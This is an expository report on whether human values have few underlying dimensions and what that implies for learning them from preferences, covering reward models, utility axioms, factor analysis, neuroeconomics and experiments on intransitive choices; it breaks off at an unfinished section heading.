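# Whether human values have a few underlying dimensions, and what that means for learning them from preferences

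## Values, preferences and what it means to count their dimensions

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research in which a machine works out what people care about from evidence, such as their choices, ratings or writing, instead of following a rule that its programmers wrote in advance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody could write such a rule in full, because no physically possible computer could evaluate every situation the rule would have to cover, and each requirement the programmers leave out risks side effects. Learning avoids the need to write the rule, but it leaves open what the system should try to recover.

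Accounts of human values differ greatly in how many dimensions they propose. If everything a person cares about comes down to a few quantities, a modest number of well-chosen questions might identify them. Otherwise, a system that has seen only a sample of someone's choices may go wrong in situations the sample didn't cover. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates a normative problem (deciding what the target should be) from an epistemic one (finding out what people want) and a dynamic one (the target changes). The dispute over dimensions is mostly epistemic, but it also affects the normative problem, because nobody can check whether a system has learned "human values" without first saying what kind of thing those are.

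### Values, preferences, utility and reward

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), an analysis of the alignment literature, found that writers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably to name the target of alignment. The differences matter here. A value is something a person cares about across many situations, such as honesty or security. A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another in one situation. Someone who values honesty may prefer a blunt answer from a doctor and tactful silence at a funeral.

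In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. That ordering might represent a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement, and it doesn't include a reason. Values such as health, humour or honesty are "thick" concepts because they both describe and evaluate, and applying them takes some work. For example, to judge whether an act was helpful, one has to guess what the other person wanted and then ask whether the act brought them closer to it.

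*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally links values and preferences. It assigns each value a function that scores how well any option fits that value, so a travel route might score high on speed and low on comfort. A person's value system is then a single ranking of all the options, with ties allowed, that combines those scores according to how much each value matters to that person. Two people can therefore agree on which route is faster and which is more comfortable, and still rank the routes differently.

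A utility function is a rule that gives every option one number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 shows that any ordering which obeys certain consistency axioms has such a representation. The numbers summarise the ranking, and nothing in the theorem requires them to exist in anyone's head. Reward, in machine learning, is a number for a single step, and the utility of a whole course of action is the sum of the rewards along the way:

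U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where s is the situation at each step and a the action taken in it. This form is more restrictive than it looks. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier, and a step-by-step score misses that unless the description of each situation carries the relevant history along.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that researchers use "reward" for several other things, including a biological signal that promotes learning. This report calls that a control signal, meaning an internal quantity, such as hunger or approval, that steers behaviour and learning. A control signal is part of the animal, unlike a reward function, which a researcher writes down or infers.

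With these terms in place, there are four views of what a value learner should recover.

- A single utility function. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds this assumption under most of the technical work, however much the methods differ: one objective can stand for what people want, and its authority does not change over time.
- A preference list, which is a record of separate preferences with no assumed structure connecting them.
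- A few compressed control signals, a compression that the forum post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* regards as the thing that might make values learnable at all.
- Rich learned values that no short list captures. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) describes them as mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn largely through language and which low-level reward signals help to tie to behaviour.

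Some older ideas fit none of these neatly. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whom *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes as a guide, thought that pursuing a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within tolerable limits, much as a body does with temperature and blood sugar. This is a reason not to treat goal pursuit as maximising one number, but it doesn't settle how many variables there are.

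### How a machine gets from choices to scores

Most current methods start from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but we can't tell from the record whether that was because of the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

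The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choices. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so annotators should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 gives 95 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Adding 50 to both scores doesn't change the probability. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, and the zero point is arbitrary.

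A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs. Engineers usually take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. In the simplest version, the language model converts a prompt and a response into a list of numerical features (4,096 in Meta's LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. A further round of training pushes the chatbot towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

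Reducing people's judgements to that one number loses a good deal of information. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by this method, annotators had to consider whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, and the developers combined their judgements into one reward signal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that this treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste as the same sort of evidence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences as if they were uniform across people and fixed over time.

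Pooling people's choices can also hide differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one of which picks option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall 50–50 split. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the pooled choices would give both options the same score, though neither group is indifferent.

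Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is rewarded for from its behaviour. The learner watches someone drive, shop or play, and looks for a reward function under which those actions would make sense. Since people make mistakes, researchers commonly assume noisy rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the choices approach perfect optimisation. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

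Behaviour alone does not settle the answer, however. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may prefer apples, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other fits the observations just as well, and it is useless for predicting next week's shopping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this example and note a related problem with a bare list of preferences, which would be extremely long and offer almost no guidance on choices nobody had recorded. To handle new cases, a learner must assume some structure, such as a small number of dimensions.

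### Counting dimensions in a table of answers

Suppose 100 people each rate 1,000 items, such as possible actions or policies, producing a table of 100,000 ratings. Suppose also that two traits determine every rating. Each item has a score for how much of each trait it involves, and each person has a weight for how strongly each trait counts for them. A person's rating of an item is the sum of their weights multiplied by the item's matching scores. For example, a person with weights 1.5 and −0.5 gives an item with scores 2 and 1 a rating of 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The people's 200 weights and the items' 2,000 scores, a total of 2,200 numbers, are therefore enough to reproduce all 100,000 ratings.

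The rank of a table is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce it exactly, which is 2 here. Real answers are affected by moods, misreadings and slips, so a real table of this shape will almost always have the highest possible rank, 100. The practical question is how closely a few directions can approximate it.

Two methods dominate this work. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, stresses that PCA is pure algebra and summarises the data without assuming anything about what produced them. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many answers by assuming that a few unobserved variables, called latent dimensions or factors, generate the answers, with some noise specific to each item. If two items depend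 on the same single factor with strengths (called loadings) of 0.8 and 0.5, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Comparing such predictions with the observed correlations can show that a model is wrong.

The psychologist Charles Spearman started this line of work in 1904, when he noticed that schoolchildren's grades in different subjects were all correlated and inferred a single factor of general intelligence. Shalizi calls the inference fallacious because other models imply the same pattern of correlations. Larger batteries of tests later produced correlations that one factor could not explain, so psychologists added more factors.

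Factor analysis has two weaknesses that affect any claim that "human values have k factors". First, factors can be rotated. An analyst who finds two dimensions and names them "security" and "openness" could replace them with two blends of the two and fit the data equally well, so the names rest more on interpretation than on the numbers. Second, the share of variance that the factors "explain" is a poor test of whether they exist. Shalizi cites simulations in which data with no factor structure yielded shares of 40 to 50%, about the typical figure in published factor studies.

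### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

The claim that human values are low-dimensional can mean that people differ on only a few factors, that only a few features drive their choices, or that a full description of their values would be short. Any of these can be true while another is false.

Factor studies of surveys count the dimensions on which people differ. The analyst normally begins by subtracting each item's average, which leaves only departures from it. If all 100 respondents give "never torture a child" the top score, that item becomes zero for everyone and no factor reflects it, although it may be the firmest conviction any of them holds. The method is designed to work this way. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* traces two traditions in psychology, one from Wundt, Helmholtz and Fechner, who studied how an individual mind works, and one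 from Galton, Cattell and Spearman, who studied how individuals differ. Factor counts from surveys belong to the second. They leave out shared convictions, which a system needs at least as much as contested ones if it is to act well.

The number of features that drive choice is different from the number of dimensions on which people differ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider, as a first approximation, treating values such as helpfulness or aesthetic quality as features over which a utility function is defined. If everyone gave the same ten features the same weights, every choice would depend on ten features, but people would not differ on any of them. A single feature can also produce many dimensions of difference. Suppose 100 parents each score the same 100 children, one from each family, giving 1 to their own child and 0 to the other 99. One feature, whether the child is their own, determines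 every score, yet the table has rank 100, or 99 after subtracting the averages. Sample-size bounds for inverse reinforcement learning depend on the number of features, so a small number of survey factors does not by itself mean that a learner needs little data.

The parents' table also has a very short description, since one sentence states it completely. But a table with low rank can have a long description length, which is the amount of information needed to state something in full. If one trait drives every answer to the 1,000 items, the rank is 1, but reproducing the table still requires 1,000 item scores, all of which have to be listed if no rule generates them. Knowing that the rank is 1 also doesn't reveal the score of a new item.

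Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives an extreme example of this, a formula with one adjustable number that can fit any dataset. The simplest version writes each data point as eight binary digits and joins all the digits into one long number between 0 and 1. Doubling that number, and discarding whatever lands to the left of the point, moves every digit one place to the left. After eight doublings the second data point is at the front, and after sixteen the third is. For 1,000 data points the number needs about 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula has compressed nothing and, as Boué says, it will not generalise. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a better measure of a model's complexity, which counts the distinguishable patterns the model can fit rather than its parameters.

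An ordinary reward model shows how much the counts can differ for a single object. It outputs one number. A model the size of LLaMA 7B computes that number from 4,096 features, and how many of them affect people's choices is an empirical question. It computes the features using about seven billion parameters, many of which encode general knowledge of language, so the parameter count is only a loose upper bound on the length of the description. The model gives a response the same score whoever is reading, so the number of factors on which it allows people to differ is zero.

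## The case for a single utility function

The idea that a value learner should recover one utility function comes from economics, and much of machine learning has adopted it. Its supporters accept that people care about many things, but claim that someone choosing between, say, better pay and a shorter commute weighs everything up into one overall verdict, and that a single number for each option can represent all such verdicts. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, this would let an observer work out from a person's choices alone what they prefer and how much they prefer it. Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both depend on this being possible. Researchers even tend to describe failures as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one its designers intended.

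### From gambles to numbers

A ranking alone doesn't show how strong a preference is. If someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, the banana might be almost as good as the apple or barely better than the chocolate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can separate these cases because it covers preferences between gambles as well as between sure things. The theory places four requirements on those preferences, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the requirements with fruit and weighted coins.

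- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement, so having no view at all breaks the axiom.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is a break-even probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
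- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin that gives A on heads and C on tails to the same coin with B in place of A. This holds for every C and every weighting of the coin that leaves heads possible.

The theorem states that preferences meet all four requirements if and only if some utility function u represents them, with the utility of a gamble equal to its average:

u(gamble) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

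where the x's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

We can find the banana's utility with one gamble. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can set the apple at 1 and the chocolate at 0. We then offer the person a choice between a banana for certain and a gamble that gives an apple with probability p and chocolate otherwise. If they take the gamble when p is 0.9, take the banana when p is 0.5, and are indifferent at 0.7, the banana's utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

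Suppose the same procedure gives an orange a utility of 0.3. We can then predict a choice that nobody has recorded. A fair coin flip between an apple and an orange is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the person should keep the banana instead. If they reliably choose the coin flip, their preferences violate at least one of the axioms.

### What a utility function leaves open

Like a reward model, a utility function can combine any number of inputs into one number. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, an introduction to research on choice, defines value as a combination of factors that include the size of a reward, its probability, the delay before it arrives and the effort needed to get it. A single utility function is therefore compatible with both low-dimensional values and very complicated ones, but not with the claim that no single consistent ranking exists.

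If someone can rank a finite list of options, we can build a utility function from the ranking by giving the worst option 1, the next 2 and so on, with equal numbers for ties. This works whether the person ranks by pleasure, duty or alphabetical order. Fitting utilities to a finite set of past choices therefore shows only that those choices were consistent, which isn't guaranteed, since people sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The single-utility view has content when utilities fitted to one set of choices predict another.

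The St Petersburg game shows how that can fail. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of money, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If we count only the winnings, this makes the game worth $2. But Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that a curve that fits people's choices in the game has to flatten so quickly that it fails in other settings.

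The obvious repair is to let utilities change with circumstances, so that an apple has one value before someone eats an orange and another afterwards. Hayden and Niv warn that this can become circular. If an option's value can depend on everything that has just happened, the theory will fit any behaviour and explain no more than a record of recent events and choices would.

Predicting a person's choices doesn't establish what they care about either. A woman who always picks tea over coffee may like tea more and choose what she likes, or like coffee more and consistently choose what she likes less. Both explanations predict the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a bias towards simpler models of decision-making cannot rule out the second explanation. A value learner therefore has to assume something about how competently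 people pursue their goals.

### Whether one reward can express every goal

Reinforcement learning applies the single-number idea to behaviour over time. According to the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards. If that is right, a reward function can express anything a person could want, however complicated.

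Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which assumptions the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. But this amount may depend on everything that happened earlier, so an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

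For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t could come before either of two futures, A or B. The axiom requires the preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when utility has the form

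u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is whatever follows and r(t) is the reward for the step. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures or erase it, but it can never reverse it.

Promises do reverse the order of preference. If a man has promised to meet a friend at the café, going there is better than going to the library, but if he promised to meet at the library, going to the library is better. No choice of γ allows both orderings. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that there are tasks no reward of this step-by-step kind can express, although efficient algorithms can determine whether a task has such a reward and, if so, construct it. Including the promise in the description of the later situation solves the problem, but this requires knowing which parts of the past matter.

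Hard limits cause a different problem, because they can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service with an average safety score of at least zero. Route A scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, while route B scores 2 for speed and −1 for safety. The firm prefers A, since B breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides between the chosen route and a very cautious route C, which scores 0 for speed and +1 for safety. Mixing A with C averages 0.5 for both speed and safety, while mixing B with C averages 1 for speed and 0 for safety. The mixture with B meets the limit and is faster, so the firm now prefers it. This violates independence, because mixing both options with C in the same proportion should not change which one the firm prefers.

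The result leaves the reward hypothesis unsettled because it depends on whether real goals satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by saying that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it, so someone can have perfectly consistent goals and act on them badly. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it's less helpful when a machine has to infer the goals from the bad decisions.

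*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that agents should have a list of separate rewards instead of a single one. It answers a stronger thesis by David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors, that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence itself. Two of its objections are that a weighted sum of several objectives can miss some of the best compromises, and that a single number cannot represent every strict priority. For example, a passenger might put safety first and use speed only to break ties. Utilities of 3 for a fast safe trip, 2 for a slow safe trip and 1 for a crash correctly rank the sure outcomes. But if the slow trip were available, this passenger would refuse any gamble between the fast trip and a crash, however small the risk. No probability of a crash would make the gamble exactly as good as the slow trip, so continuity fails and no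 expected-utility function fits.

People may hold such absolute priorities less often than they claim. Someone who says that no convenience justifies any risk to life, but who drives to the shops, has accepted some trade-off between the two.

The other objections are mostly about design. An agent that tracks comfort and cost separately can adjust quickly when its owner's priorities change, but one that has only received the combined number has no basis for doing so. Separate rewards also help an agent detect when a trade-off is unfamiliar. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can detect that this trade-off is new, it can shut down or ask a person. They also point out that Silver and his co-authors' example of an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles,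 and ends up inventing new technology to get more, closely resembles the standard cautionary tale about a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

These are good reasons to keep the components of a reward visible, but weaker reasons to think that no overall utility function exists, since Vamplew and colleagues suggest that a deployed agent might use one to decide between its objectives.

### The search for a common currency in the brain

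Economists usually claim only that people choose *as if* they were maximising utility. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who shoots as if he had worked out the geometry but doesn't need to know any. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, have generally looked for utility values in the brain itself. Finding them would provide evidence for utility that doesn't come from choices alone.

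In a 2012 review of brain imaging, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain has a "common currency", with one region tracking the subjective value of very different goods. That region is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) summarises the findings for the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a deeper structure involved in reward. Activity in both regions rises with the expected value of what people are looking at, whether food, money, attractive faces or moral outcomes. This activity also predicts the rates at which people trade such goods for one another.

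Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, tested whether the signal depends on how people receive the information. Their subjects chose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. The front part of the vmPFC tracked subjective value in both cases, and a classifier trained on brain activity from the visual trials could decode value in the auditory ones, and vice versa. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes similar evidence from the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where some neurons encode the reward an odour signals, but do so less once the animal has drunk its fill of the matching juice.

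Another argument for a common scale is that it gives the brain less to store and update. Without one, the brain would need a separate exchange rate for each of the 190 pairs among 20 goods, and would have to revise 19 of them whenever one good's value changed. With a common scale, it needs 20 values and revises only one. Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument.

Hayden and Niv reply that none of this demonstrates stored values. They define a value as a number that an option has independently of the alternatives, on a single scale for every kind of good. Researchers estimate values from choices, so anything that influences choice, including attention and the vigour of a movement, will correlate with those estimates. In one early experiment, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one.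 This looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Some later studies found steadier responses, but Hayden and Niv think most show the same dependence on the alternatives.

Hayden and Niv raise a similar doubt about a study in which monkeys chose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. A classifier could identify the amount on offer from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex with above-chance accuracy, but it may have been distinguishing four different things rather than four points on a scale. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which two pictures that each stand for 0.1 ml should together produce the same response as a single picture that stands for 0.2 ml. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried it.

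Experiments that interfere directly with the brain should be more informative than correlations, but their results conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as showing that values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex are causally linked to choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part of the region did not affect choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other brain areas also represent subjective value and that manipulating them changes decisions.

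Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner can strengthen its tendency to take actions that turn out better than expected, and end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It now always gets the most juice possible, but the strengths don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the last two are equally good.

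An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Subjects learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. It had been the right choice in its own pair, but it was worth less than an option that sometimes brought rewards.

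Sripada answers that such learning still uses a common currency, even if the later choices don't. The learner adjusts each tendency according to the total reward that followed, which combines food, safety and whatever else it seeks. Sripada concedes that people who use mental shortcuts don't compare the overall values of their options, but argues that they learn which shortcut to use from how well each has worked. He also accepts that the evidence on several of these points is contested.

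Sripada concedes more in his treatment of inconsistent choices. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. Adding a third candidate very similar to A roughly halves A's share and leaves B's mostly unchanged. A Bradley–Terry model extended to three options can't reproduce this with fixed scores, because A and B would still have equal shares. Sripada attributes the change to shifts in employers' attention. They choose B when they think about work, and split between A and the new candidate when they think about personality. On his account, value is the mechanism that produces preferences, and it needn't obey economists' consistency axioms.

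That may well be right about brains, but it gives up much of what would make a utility function useful for learning values. The employers' choices no longer reveal a fixed worth for candidate A. A number that operates only during learning is closer to a control signal than to a utility for each option, and the behaviour it produces can mislead an observer. Someone who watched the juice-seeking learner pick the third action every time would conclude that it valued the third above the fourth, even though both had always given three drops.

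## The case for many separate preferences

If people can learn what to do without learning what each option is worth, there may be no utility function for an observer to recover. They may instead have many separate preferences, each about particular options, and form some of them only when asked. If so, we should expect people to contradict themselves, and their answers on one matter to be of little use in predicting their answers on another. Psychologists have looked for the contradictions mainly in choices between gambles, while political scientists have measured how well people's opinions on different issues predict one another.

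### Choices that run in a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but doesn't trust small differences in IQ scores. If two candidates' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Bob has 123 and four years, and Cal has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Cal, because the IQ gaps are too small to count, but prefers Cal to Ann.

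To see whether people choose like this, Tversky designed five gambles. The prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the odds hard to judge. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who mostly took the bigger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series, but the better odds when the gambles were at opposite ends. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair.

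Six of the students had cyclic preferences, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was significant by Tversky's statistical test. One student preferred each gamble to the next in the series at least 75% of the time, yet chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had obeyed it.

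In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students who seemed likely to use a threshold, 15 of 36, and adjusted the gaps between applicants' scores to suit them. About 31% of the triples of applicants formed cycles. The threshold rule predicted 30%, while the best-fitting transitive account predicted 20%.

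### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found a different kind of contradiction. They paired a safe bet with a long shot of about the same average value. For example, the safe bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

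Under any utility function, people should put a higher price on the bet they choose. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale of 1 to 4, and just as high for the choices they later contradicted, so they did not seem indifferent.

Careless answers can't explain these reversals. The best-fitting model of careless answering predicts equally many contradictions in each direction, but in 42.5% of responses students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, and in only 3.1% did they choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet. Reversals were less common among 66 other students who stated what they would pay to buy a bet, because this lowered their prices for the long shots. Reversals persisted when 14 students played for real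 money, and Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them again among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downwards enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Across the 49 pairs of bets in their second experiment, the potential losses strongly predicted which bet people chose but not the prices they set, while the relative size of the winnings affected prices but not choices. This is good evidence that people construct some preferences on the spot, because the way the experimenter asks helps to determine the answer. A machine that learned from a student's choices would rank the two bets in the opposite order from one that learned from the same student's prices.

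### Whether the cycles are real

In Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), a student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to choose from. She picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. This looks like a cycle, but she always chooses whichever place is nearer to where she has just taught:

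| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

At every moment she has a perfectly consistent ranking. The cycle appears only when the student adds up her choices across the week.

Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student chose it more than half the time, so he could have mistaken changing rankings for intransitive ones. Regenwetter and colleagues instead ask whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. Any such mixture must satisfy

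P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for every three options. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must therefore pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's gambles, only one of the eight students violated these limits by more than chance could explain. The student who chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time broke six of the 20 limits, but not by enough to be significant. Of 107 other datasets, which pooled choices across people, 12 fell outside the limits and four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. In the team's new experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, one student showed significant violations, in two of the sets. In simulations, their test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, so it would probably have detected widespread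 intransitivity.

Later work has mostly counted against Tversky's explanation. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted any threshold rule of this kind, and *Risky decision making* (2016) concluded that the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity was inconclusive. But in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) report that cycles can be the most common pattern for some specially designed lotteries, even after allowing for transitive explanations.

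Their lotteries build on the mathematical fact that lottery A can beat B more often than not, and B can beat C, while C beats A. For example, suppose A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal probability, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average. If we draw one prize from each of two lotteries, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine. Anyone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Real cycles therefore probably exist, but they seem to be rare outside experiments designed to produce them.

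### What it takes to represent a cycle

The mixture account rescues transitivity, but it doesn't rescue a single fixed utility function, since the adviser has three different rankings. The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit her choices because, as *TODO* (2024) shows, its probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. Odds of two to one correspond to a difference of about 0.69. To match her choices, the scores would have to satisfy

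r(alumni centre) − r(library) = 0.69
r(library) − r(coffee shop) = 0.69
r(coffee shop) − r(alumni centre) = 0.69

The left-hand sides add to zero, because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, but the right-hand sides add to 2.07. If we keep only the first two equations, the model predicts she will choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop 80% of the time, but she does so 33% of the time. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the best fit gives all three places the same score and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

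*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a general preference model, which can represent cycles because it scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. A small example shows how this can work. Give each option two numbers, and let the score for X over Y be

s(X over Y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Swapping X and Y reverses the sign, as it should. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (−1, −1), the score for A over B is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, for B over C it is 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) = 1, and for C over A it is (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1. If we replace the difference in rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with these scores, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time.

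This flexibility leaves the model unable to recommend any of the three options to someone who has to pick one, because each loses to another. Representing the cycle may also hide a simpler explanation. If the student had recorded the day of the week, an ordinary score for each place on each day would have predicted all of his adviser's choices.

### Whether inconsistent values can be a target

Some writers conclude that people are too inconsistent to have a fixed set of values that a machine could learn. *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* quotes the essay *AI Alignment Problem: 'Human Values' Don't Actually Exist*, which argues that people's values are fluid, often contradict one another and don't form an ordered set of preferences. It also quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that values this inconsistent and changeable can never be programmed into a machine. The post itself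 takes the inconsistency as a sign of compression, which would make values easier to learn.

The gambling experiments don't justify such a strong conclusion. Tversky's gambles were worth between $1.46 and $1.83 on average. Widening the gaps between their odds reduced the number of students who met his screening criterion from 13 out of 36 to 6. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the average values of their bets. People may contradict themselves over options this close in value and still reliably prefer either of them to losing a month's pay. A system could learn the reliable preferences and leave the close cases undecided.

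People also don't always stand by contradictory answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for real money. One had chosen the safer bet three times, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at between 500 and 650. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he preferred, buy that back for 400 and repeat the process, gaining 150 points each time. Six of the 11 students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this trick. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt.

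But the revised answers may not be the true ones, because the experimenter pressed harder whenever a student resisted. A value learner would have to decide whether to trust the choice, the price or the revised answer. That is partly a normative question, and more data of the same kind won't settle it.

### How much of political opinion is one of a kind

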